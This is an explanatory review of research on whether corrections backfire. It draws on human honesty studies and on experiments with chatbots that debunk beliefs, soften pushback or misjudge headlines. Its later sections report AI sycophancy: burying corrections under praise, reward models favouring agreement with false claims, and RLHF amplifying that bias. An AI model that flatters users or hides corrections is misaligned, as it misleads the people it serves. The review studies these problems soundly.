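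Someone can be honest for three days without raising a painful subject, so Levine and Cohen also set up conversations that people tend to avoid. In one experiment, participants and someone close to them honestly discussed personal and potentially difficult questions. In another, participants gave someone close to them negative feedback. Again the speakers enjoyed the conversations more than they had expected, and listeners reacted less negatively than expected, according to *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, a press release from Levine's business school, Chicago Booth. The listeners' reactions are closer to the apricot case, where the rater has to predict how the user will react.

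Honesty may also help when one person wants the other to change. In *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, Le and colleagues (2025) had couples discuss a change one partner wanted the other to make. More honest requests were associated with greater well-being for both partners and more motivation to change, according to the University of Rochester. But the couples chose how honest to be, and people in happy relationships may find honesty easier.

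### Feedback that people want more than others think

People often withhold information that would help someone. In a pilot study for *"Just Letting You Know…"* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022), researchers went onto a university campus with an obvious mark on their faces, such as smeared lipstick or chocolate. Of the 155 people who took a survey and said they had noticed the mark, only four mentioned it to the researcher. When asked why they had kept quiet, 40% gave reasons about the researcher, such as not wanting to cause embarrassment, and 37% gave reasons about themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude. Only 3% of the comments mentioned that speaking up might help.

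In the first full experiment, 721 people each imagined three of ten workplace situations, which ranged from sweat stains on a shirt to rude emails. Some imagined noticing a colleague's problem and estimated how much the colleague would want to know. The others imagined having the problem themselves and said how much they would want to know. Abi-Esber and colleagues reported in a 2020 poster that, across the ten situations, the first group's estimates were 0.49 SD lower than the second group's answers. The gap was larger when more was at stake, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*.

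When Abi-Esber and colleagues also studied real feedback, including feedback between friends, receivers valued it about as much as they had expected to. This suggests that the mistake lies mainly with the givers, rather than with receivers who claim to want criticism and then resent it. In a public-speaking contest with prize money, speakers who received a smaller amount of constructive feedback also improved less.

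Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the feedback paper's four authors, in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies committing misconduct. According to the feedback paper's author note, Gino had a supporting role in conceiving and writing it, and others ran the studies and analysed the data.

The researchers deliberately chose problems that the other person didn't know about, could fix and would benefit from fixing. The apricot user can fix the problem by not buying the seeds. But unlike someone with smeared lipstick, the user may be acting out of conviction and may deny that there is a problem.

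### Hearing and discussing opposing views

In *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019) asked people to predict how bad they would feel when exposed to opposing political views. Clinton voters overestimated how upset they would be by Donald Trump's inaugural address and by statements from Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans both made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators. The five studies had 2,455 participants in total, according to a blog post by Bownds (2019).

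Conversation with an opponent seems to go better still. In *Misplaced Divides?*, Wald, Kardas and Epley (2024) first asked 450 Americans to imagine a ten-minute conversation with a stranger about a topic such as abortion, gun control or belief in God. People told to imagine a stranger who agreed with them expected the conversation to score 6.89 out of 10 on a measure that combined enjoyment and learning with low awkwardness and hostility, compared with 3.37 among those told to imagine a stranger who disagreed.

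The researchers then had 198 people hold real conversations in a Chicago laboratory. Participants underestimated how positive the conversation would be by 0.65 SD when they knew their partner agreed with them and by 1.80 SD when they knew their partner disagreed. Afterwards, the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. Pairs who disagreed spent at least as long on the topic as pairs who agreed, so they hadn't just changed the subject. Research assistants who watched the recordings saw very little hostility.

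A third experiment, with 216 people on video calls, tested whether the conversation itself made the difference. Some pairs talked to each other, while in other pairs each person recorded a statement of their views and then watched their partner's recording. The table shows the average ratings from people who disagreed with their partner, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Conversation, expected | Conversation, actual | Recording, expected | Recording, actual |
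|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much I like my partner | 5.12 | 8.04 | 5.29 | 6.07 |
| How much my partner likes me | 4.45 | 7.24 | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| How similar our opinions are | 2.18 | 5.69 | 2.07 | 2.80 |
| How far my partner holds false beliefs | 4.24 | 2.16 | 4.31 | 4.38 |

People expected much the same from a conversation as from a recording, but the conversation went far better. Some of their forecasts for recordings were about right. A correction the reader can't answer is more like a recording, while a chatbot lets the user reply. But Wald and colleagues warn that text lacks some of the social cues that make spoken conversation pleasant, so their results may not carry over to a written chat.

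Most of these forecasts were also about the forecaster's own experience, and people who are too pessimistic about their own feelings may not make the same mistake about a stranger's. In a follow-up survey of 400 people, though, 69% preferred a partner who agreed, and this preference didn't differ significantly between people choosing for themselves and people advising a friend or relative.

### Why people expect the worst

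One explanation is that people think about the awkward moment and overlook the value of what they have to say. The reasons people gave for not mentioning the lipstick fit this explanation well. To test it further, Abi-Esber and colleagues asked people to judge how much a receiver wanted feedback after either taking the receiver's perspective or imagining that someone else would deliver the feedback. Abi-Esber explains in an article about the work that both approaches made the judgments more accurate, and taking the receiver's perspective worked better, but neither made them fully accurate.

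People also expect listeners to hold more extreme views than they do. In the video-call experiment, people who disagreed found their partner's opinions much closer to their own than they had expected. Dorison and colleagues found that people underestimated how much they would agree with their opponents, and that this led to their mistaken forecasts. Climate sceptics may have made a similar mistake about other sceptics. When Dorison and colleagues corrected people's forecasts, the tendency to avoid opposing views fell by 24–34%, which is good evidence that these forecasts affect what people choose to hear.

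People never find out how an avoided conversation would have gone. Suppose ten people would each rate a difficult conversation 7 out of 10. Five of them expect a 9, have the conversation and learn that it is a 7. The other five expect a 4, avoid the conversation and still expect a 4. The group's average expectation falls from 6.5 to 5.5, even though no conversation went badly. Similarly, raters who withhold corrections may hear about a correction that went wrong, but they never learn when a correction they withheld would have gone well.

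### Avoiding political conversation, and failing to learn from it

Many Americans avoid talking about politics because they fear conflict or isolation, according to *Politically knowledgeable ideologues believe they are less effective in political conversations* (Combs, 2026). In newer research that Combs cites, Groenendyk and colleagues argue that expecting conflict can be self-fulfilling. For example, if mild-mannered people stay out of political arguments because they expect a fight, the people who remain are more likely to start one. Collins and colleagues found that people underestimate how willing their opponents are to learn about other views. Practice seems to help, since Geiger and colleagues found that people who took part in civic discussions expected less discomfort in later ones.

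Experience doesn't always correct people's forecasts. *Misremembered Forecasts* (2010) found in five studies that people remember their predictions as having matched what happened. Someone who dreaded a conversation that went well may later recall having expected it to go well, and so dread the next one just as much.

It is even harder to learn whether a conversation changed the other person's mind. Combs reanalysed two experiments from early 2020 in which Americans chatted with an anonymous partner on a messaging app. In one, Democrats and Republicans tried to persuade each other about immigration or gun control. In the other, pairs of Democrats tried to agree on the best candidate to run against Trump. Combs compared people's estimates of their own influence with how far their partners' opinions had moved.

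Each experiment measured opinions in two ways. On all four measures, people whose partners had moved towards their view believed they had slightly more influence, but the difference was barely significant on one (p = 0.044) and not significant on the other three. People who knew more about politics thought they had less influence, though they had no less than others. Someone who has spent years arguing with believers in natural cures may therefore have little idea which arguments worked.

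### Pleasant conversations and changed minds

Because people judge their influence poorly, a pleasant conversation is weak evidence of a successful correction. In their third experiment, Wald and colleagues also measured people's opinions before and after the conversation. On a scale from −5 (full support for the other side) to 5 (full support for their original side), people who disagreed with their partner moved from 4.13 to 2.64. This shift is the opposite of backfire, but some of it may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had chosen the topics on which each pair disagreed most. The experiment also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the other side.

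Talking was much more enjoyable than watching a recording, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far their opinions moved. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The conversations may have been pleasant partly because people left things unsaid. Research assistants rated the disagreement that disagreeing pairs expressed when they talked at 1.76 out of 5, compared with 4.26 in the recordings. After talking, people also thought their partners' opinions were more moderate than they were. Similarly, a friendly conversation about apricot seeds that barely mentioned cyanide could leave the user happy and convinced that the chatbot more or less agreed with them.

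The Chicago experiment also excluded some of the conversations most likely to go wrong, because participants could refuse topics, and 94 of the 198 refused at least one. The Psychologist, a British magazine, points out that people may behave better when they know that researchers are watching, and that strangers who talk once don't have the history of a family that has the same argument every week.

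### When candour does harm

Political disagreement can damage family ties. Combs cites Chen and Rohla, who used phone-location data to show that Thanksgiving dinners in 2016 were shorter when hosts and guests came from areas that voted for different parties. The data don't show what anyone said at dinner or whether anyone's beliefs changed.

Honesty can also hurt someone for no benefit. The review *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) gives the examples of telling people that you dislike their gift or their cooking, which can undermine a relationship. People may not notice such harm. In experiments by Levine and Munguia Gomez (2020), honesty sometimes hurt others because the people being honest avoided finding out what effect it would have.

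Many people judge an unwelcome truth by whether the listener can use it. In an example from a Chicago Booth article on lying, a colleague asks what you think of an ugly suit they plan to wear for a presentation. If the presentation is about to start and they have nothing else to wear, people tend to find a kind lie acceptable. If the colleague asks the day before, most people favour the truth. The apricot user is still writing the shopping list, so there is time to act on a correction.

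The article also describes research by Levine and colleagues on situations where the truth would hurt and a lie would give comfort or hope. People deciding what to say often thought it best to say nothing, but those on the receiving end preferred the comforting lie. A seriously ill patient, for example, may find a doctor's silence about the future more disturbing than false hope. A rater who chooses silence to spare the user's feelings could therefore be wrong about how the user will feel, as well as about what the user will believe.

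## What happens when AI systems correct people

A chatbot can also spare a user's feelings by correcting the user so gently that they miss the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* measured how often language models do this and how it affects people's beliefs. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements from exam questions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers about it. These indirect requests are closer to the apricot case, where the false claim comes up in passing.

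### Corrections that readers miss

The researchers labelled four kinds of phrase in the replies: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise, and confirmation that the statement is at least partly true. When the student or professor asked for help, only 65% of replies contained any pushback. About 29% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and the affirming part usually came first. The models pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. Replies averaged 47 lines, and the pushback typically took up only two or three of them.

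The researchers then showed some of these replies to 300 paid online participants, 100 each in English, German and Chinese. Each participant read five replies of one type: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants to pick the three best search terms from each reply. Participants also rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading the reply.

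Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings towards the truth. Even then, participants rated the false statements as inaccurate only 47% of the time in English and 44% in German. After indirect pushback alone, they did so 29% of the time in both languages.

Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed ratings. Politeness norms might explain this, but so might chance, since each language had only about 25 people per type of reply. The researchers also used different statements and replies for each language, so the Chinese texts may have differed in other ways.

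A rater who prefers the softened apricot reply because the plain one might backfire could therefore be choosing a reply that has no effect. A correction can fail even if the user doesn't resist it. They may skim past "many doctors would question this" to get to the shopping list.

The experiment is a limited guide to the apricot case. Few people feel strongly about exam facts in astronomy or statistics, so it hardly tests whether blunt wording provokes people who do. The researchers chose statements that at least one model had failed to challenge when asked directly, so many participants probably found them hard to judge. Because the researchers used real replies instead of rewriting one reply in four ways, the explicit refutations may have contained better explanations as well as clearer verdicts. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can compare types of reply but can't measure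 backfire.

The researchers also tried making the models begin their replies with "Wait a minute". This increased pushback and reduced some of the praise and hedging, but made the models challenge true statements more often. The researchers didn't test those replies on people.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Another line of research includes some beliefs that people do care about. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI had substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. They then tried to find out why in two new experiments, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026).

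Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model summed up the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only participants whose rating was at least 50. These participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued against the theory, before rating their confidence in the same sentence again.

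The first experiment, with 1,290 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The second, with 903 people and a newer model, added a control group that chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The table shows the main results.

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original conversation | 10.9 |
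| First | The same, after a notice that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| First | The same, presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI instructed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Original conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One message tailored to the person's reasons | 11.8 |
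| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The only change that clearly weakened the effect was having the chatbot argue against the theory with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead of evidence and reasoning. Reactance theory suggests that people should defend their beliefs when they are told of an attempt to persuade them, or when they are in a debate, but neither made a detectable difference. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so they could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

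Warmth didn't seem to help much either. When told to inform or be brief, the chatbot made far less effort to build rapport, but belief fell about as much as in the original conversation. Belief also fell more in conversations where the chatbot gave more evidence and referred more often to sources and experts, but not in those where it built more rapport. This second finding is only a correlation, and a participant's opening message may influence both the chatbot's reply and how much the participant's belief changes.

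Some participants whose belief hadn't fallen wrote that they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against their belief. In the version without evidence, 12.9% of people made such comments, compared with 7.5% in the others. The difference is barely significant, and the model that classified the comments made some mistakes. But it fits the finding that people can miss a correction when its wording is indirect.

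In the second experiment, the original conversation reduced belief by about 13 points (0.88 SD) more than the unrelated chat did. That is unusually large for a correction, but the narrow range of starting scores inflates the SD figure. Everyone had to start at 50 or above, so the starting scores had an SD of only about 15. With an SD of 25, the same 13 points would be about 0.5 SD.

The 2026 experiments measured belief right after the conversation, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the 2024 follow-up. A lasting effect is unusual, because the effects of corrections and arguments fade quickly in most other studies.

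### Does it matter that the source is an AI?

These results may not depend on people seeing the AI as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but GPT-4o wrote every reply. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience. The label made no significant difference, although about a fifth of the "expert" group suspected that they were talking to an AI.

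Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to make a chatbot more persuasive on health topics, because people would feel less pressure from a machine and argue back less. Claude Sonnet 4 discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with British and American participants who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Compared with a control group that talked about the fire service, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person.

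Contrary to the prediction, the AI label also made people feel that their freedom was under more threat, but belief still fell in that group. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for more of the gap between the labels than the difference in perceived threat did. However, participants rated both after the conversation, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to rate their conversation partner as neutral.

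The size of the gap is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, with no equivalent exclusion in the AI group. If those people were generally harder to convince, leaving them out made the human label look more persuasive than it was. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that these conversations work because people trust machines more than humans. In the apricot case, a user might be somewhat less receptive to a chatbot than to a nurse giving the same explanation.

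People are also less persuaded by an AI they suspect of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 discussed economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with 2,144 Americans who held them. Agreement fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

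People who had read the warning wrote more and argued more, but on average they still moved towards the position they were arguing against. A rater who saw only their replies might have concluded that the corrections were backfiring.

### How many people moved the wrong way?

None of the AI conversations raised average belief in the claims they disputed, but how many individuals' belief rose is less clear. Costello and colleagues analysed written comments from 1,058 people in the first experiment, leaving out the version without evidence. Belief had not fallen for 474 of them (45%). That figure includes people whose rating stayed the same, so the share whose belief rose must be smaller, but the researchers don't report it separately.

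Even a separate count would need a comparison with the control group, because some ratings rise by chance. In Ballot and colleagues' control group, individual changes had an SD of only 5.8 points, so if the changes roughly follow a bell curve, few people would rise by 12 points or more without a correction. If many more people rose that much after talking to the AI, that would be good evidence of backfire in a minority.

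In the AI group, individual changes had a much larger SD of 16.7 points. We can't tell from the average and the SD whether some people's belief fell a long way while others hardly moved, or whether a few people's belief rose. The scale also limits how large an increase people can report. Participants in both of Costello and colleagues' experiments started at around 81 out of 100 on average, and someone who starts at 100 can't report a stronger belief afterwards.

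The closest result to backfire in Costello and colleagues' data came from people who believed that COVID-19 vaccines cause widespread serious harm, whose average belief rose by 5.6 points after the AI argued against it. But there were only 14 of them, and individual changes in the first experiment had an SD of roughly 20 points, so chance would typically move their average by about 5 points. The study also covered 18 topics, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a rise by chance. Ballot and colleagues' much larger experiment, which recruited people with negative attitudes to these vaccines, found a clear fall in belief.

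In the second experiment, the AI reduced belief even among people who called their theory very or extremely important, the group where worldview backfire should appear if it were common. Their belief fell by an average of 9.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 14.7 points among everyone else. People with deeply held beliefs may resist more, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

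### Fact-checks that made judgment worse

An AI can also mislead people by getting the facts wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw ones written by people, and a control group saw none. Half the participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the other half chose which they would share.

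ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false and expressing uncertainty about 13.

Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks narrowed it by 4.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The harm was clearer for two kinds of headlines. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it rated as uncertain rose by about 9 points.

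Neither result is backfire. In the first, readers accepted a mistaken correction, so the message moved them in the direction it argued for. In the second, the message took no side, and readers may have taken its uncertainty as a sign that the headline could be true. The second result should still worry anyone who wants to soften a correction by making the facts sound less certain. The finding rests on only two headlines, though, and the researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis.

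When most claims are true, mislabeling even a minority of them can make most "false" verdicts wrong. Suppose someone checks 100 headlines, 90 of them true, with a system that has ChatGPT 3.5's error rates. The system would label 18 true headlines and nine false ones as false, so two-thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. Current models have far more factual knowledge than ChatGPT 3.5 did, so this experiment is a poor guide to how often they make such mistakes, but it is still useful evidence of what can happen when they do.

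When researchers randomly assigned people to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief in the headlines. Other participants could choose whether to see the fact-checks. They were more likely to believe false headlines when they had opened the fact-check than when they hadn't, even if it correctly called the headline false. This may not be a backfire, because people may have chosen to check the headlines they already found believable.

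### Are language models unusually persuasive?

The broader evidence doesn't show that language models are more persuasive than people, though the conspiracy experiments might suggest it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. The average difference was negligible, at 0.02 SD. Results varied widely between studies, so models probably do better than people in some settings and worse in others.

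The seven studies in the meta-analysis don't include the conspiracy conversations, and two of the 12 comparisons used ratings of how persuasive a message seemed instead of changes in belief. The meta-analysis also can't show whether AI messages backfire, because it compares them with human messages rather than with no message. Its results do fit Costello and colleagues' explanation that a person with the same evidence might do as well. Few people could recall the relevant facts about whichever conspiracy theory a stranger named.

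AI systems can also persuade people to believe false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports the reverse of the debunking effect in its title. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, tried to steer them towards the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 85% and 35% for human partners.

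Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human partners' did not. About half of Claude's advice was deliberately wrong, so quiz takers had good reason to become wary. The experiment can't show whether people would also grow tired of a chatbot that keeps correcting them and is always right.

### Users who leave or look elsewhere

A correction can change a user's mind and still drive them away. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 18 of the 354 people who began the full conversation left before the final rating. Only three of the 367 who received a single message did so, and five of the 208 who had an unrelated chat. Five of the 18 had technical faults. The rest may have left because they were annoyed, or because the conversation took longer.

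These losses are too few to mask an average backfire. To cancel the 13-point benefit among the 336 people who stayed, the 18 who left would have had to raise their belief by an average of nearly 250 points on a 100-point scale. Dropout was much higher in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, at 43% for the AI label and 48% for the expert label. But people leave long online surveys for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the corrections made them leave.

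Dropout from a paid experiment is also a poor measure of how often people would leave in ordinary use. Participants lose money if they leave, but a chatbot user can close the window, start a new conversation or switch to another product at no cost.

DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants whether they trusted AI and would use it again to challenge their opinions. The strong warning about bias lowered trust by 0.10 SD and willingness by 0.20 SD. But everyone in the experiment received a correction, so it could not measure how being corrected affects trust or willingness. That would require a randomly assigned group of users whose false claims the chatbot did not correct.

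None of these experiments followed corrected users to see whether they came back, trusted the next answer less or turned to a more agreeable chatbot. Turning to another chatbot could even reverse the effect on belief. If the plain reply lowers the apricot user's belief from 6 to 5, and another chatbot then praises the idea and raises it to 7, an experiment that ended after the first conversation would count the correction as a success. The two-month follow-up in 2024 suggests that such reversals were uncommon among people who had agreed to discuss their beliefs for a study, but someone who only wanted a shopping list might react differently.

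## Whether backfire judgments are reliable enough to train on

Developers seldom learn what a user went on to believe, so they train chatbots on raters' judgments instead. Suppose a developer asks raters to flag every draft correction that they expect to backfire, then trains the chatbot to avoid the flagged ones. The flags would have to meet three requirements:

1. Raters agree about which corrections to flag.
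2. The corrections they flag do backfire, or at least do so much more often than the rest.
3. The flags stay accurate while the chatbot is learning from them, even though training favours any reply that scores well, whether or not it deserves to.

Evidence from neighbouring subjects suggests that backfire flags would struggle with all three.

### Do raters agree?

If one rater flags the plain apricot reply and another passes it, what the chatbot learns depends on who rated the reply. The closest evidence on agreement comes from mental health, where raters also have to guess how a stranger will take a message. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that language models had written to invented users. After a joint 90-minute practice session, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight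 qualities, including how likely it was to cause harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The correlation was 0.161 for likelihood of harm, and the highest for any of the eight qualities was 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention-deficit disorder.

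The raters' scores typically differed from the average by only about half a point. But if most replies deserve similar scores, even small disagreements can obscure the differences between replies.

Averaging more raters helps if their disagreements are random. When one rater has a reliability of $r$, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a single-rater reliability of $r$ = 0.161, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.37, and it would take 16 raters to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent. However, the raters' disagreements weren't random. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for how well they stated the AI's limits, because few of them told the user outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so averaging the two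 psychiatrists' scores gives a rating that matches neither standard.

The psychiatrists also worried about different outcomes. One looked first for direct harm, while another feared replies so cold that the user "closes the chat and doesn't try again". Raters could disagree about the apricot replies in the same way, with one thinking about cyanide and the other about the user leaving.

Clinicians agreed with each other much more when they judged what a chatbot had done. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, gave six clinicians a detailed scoring guide and 90 simulated conversations with users at varying risk of suicide. The guide covered points such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, compared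 with 0.15 overall for the psychiatrists.

The two studies differ in many ways, so the scoring guide may not explain the whole gap. Bentley and colleagues also work for Spring Health, which developed the test and employs the clinicians. Even with the guide, the three clinicians who judged each conversation were unanimous on only three-quarters of their verdicts. The most common disagreement between any two of them was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm".

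Percent agreement can make raters look more reliable than they are, especially when they are looking for something rare. If two raters each flag 2% of corrections at random, they will agree 96% of the time, almost always because neither flagged anything. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots behave as counsellors, a language model and human experts agreed on whether a conversation was harmful in 78–87% of cases. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39.

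### How often a flag would be right

Raters can agree that a message will backfire and still be wrong. Previous experiments show that people forecast the effects of similar messages poorly, and that ratings of persuasiveness only weakly predict which message works better. Backfire is also rare, which makes it even harder to predict.

Suppose 2% of corrections backfire, and raters catch 60% of these but also wrongly flag 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 corrections, 20 backfire, and raters flag 12 of them. They also flag 294 of the other 980. So 12 of the 306 flags, or about 4%, are right.

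If a share $p$ of all corrections backfire, the chance that a flagged one does is

$$P(\text{backfire} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.6p}{0.6p + 0.3(1-p)}$$

The table shows how this changes when backfire is more common but the raters are no better.

| Corrections that backfire | Flags per 1,000 corrections | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 306 | 12 | 4% |
| 10% | 330 | 60 | 18% |
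| 25% | 375 | 150 | 40% |
| 33.3% | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 300 | 67% |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than a third of corrections backfire. Nothing in the experiments on factual corrections suggests a rate near that. The rate might be that high for a narrow class of messages, such as endorsements from a politician the reader dislikes, and flags would be more useful there.

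Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more backfires. At a base rate of 2%, if raters caught every backfire but still flagged 30% of the other cases, only about 6% of their flags would be correct. If they caught only 60% of backfires but flagged just 1% of the other cases, about 55% would be correct.

These rates are invented, and real raters could do better or worse. The climate sceptics who forecast other sceptics' reactions expected 56 of the 60 news articles to backfire, although the articles persuaded readers on average. The same arithmetic applies when OpenAI searches for rare conversations about suicide or psychosis. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

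Inaccurate flags could still help researchers decide what to test. In the first example, about 3.9% of flagged corrections backfire, compared with 1.2% of unflagged ones. Researchers who can test only a few corrections would find about twice as many backfires by testing flagged ones as by testing a random sample.

### Corrections that nobody sends

Suppose the chatbot in this example learns to withhold any correction that raters would flag. It now sends 694 corrections, and eight of them backfire. The backfire rate has fallen from 2% to 1.2%, so the developer may conclude that the flags work. But the chatbot has also withheld 294 corrections that would not have backfired. The developer can't tell from the data that those flags were wrong, because no user received the corrections.

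The mistake can also reinforce itself. In the next round of training, raters compare replies that the retrained chatbot writes. If most of these leave out the correction or make it vague, raters have few chances to reward a plain one, even if they would have liked it.

The developer could break this cycle by sending a random selection of flagged corrections anyway. In the remaining cases, the chatbot would only answer the user's request. The developer would later ask both groups what they believe, to test whether flagged corrections do harm on average. This avoids having to identify which users a correction backfired on, which is nearly impossible because individual answers are so noisy. With about 400 users in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD.

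Many users would ignore the follow-up question, and those who answered might not be typical. It would also be wrong to leave someone uninformed about cyanide for the sake of an experiment. For dangerous claims, the developer could compare the plain reply with the softened one, but that wouldn't show whether either works better than saying nothing.

### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

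Because a reward model learns from raters' choices and not their reasons, labels meant to prevent backfire may also reward sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias can grow. In the standard theory, training changes the probability that a chatbot gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

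Here $r$ is the score the reward model gives a reply, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the apricot claim in 20% of its replies before training, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply one point above every correcting one. The odds of agreeing start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by $e^{\beta}$. After training, the chatbot agrees in 40% of its replies if $\beta$ = 1, and in 83% if $\beta$ = 3.

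Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models have such a bias. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

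They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, the winning reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. So training on preferences strengthens whichever tendency the reward model favours, which need not be sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Such a rater could defend this choice by saying that correction would only make the user hold the belief more firmly. One remedy is to subtract points from replies that agree with a false claim. In the apricot example, a one-point penalty would bring agreement back to 20%. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply only hints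 at it.

Users often prefer agreeable chatbots too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

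Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60% and the most agreeable one 9%.

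In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most agreeable one 4.47. They also found the accurate version less satisfying than the other three and trusted it less than the uninstructed version. Its instructions probably changed its tone as well as how often it disagreed, so people may have disliked its tone more than its honesty.

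People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. They moved to a more extreme position in 19% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 26–28% for the others. Naveed and Fain don't report a statistical test of that difference, but if being challenged made people's views more extreme, one would expect the accurate version to have the higher rate. Raters who judged by how users felt would still have marked down the accurate version.

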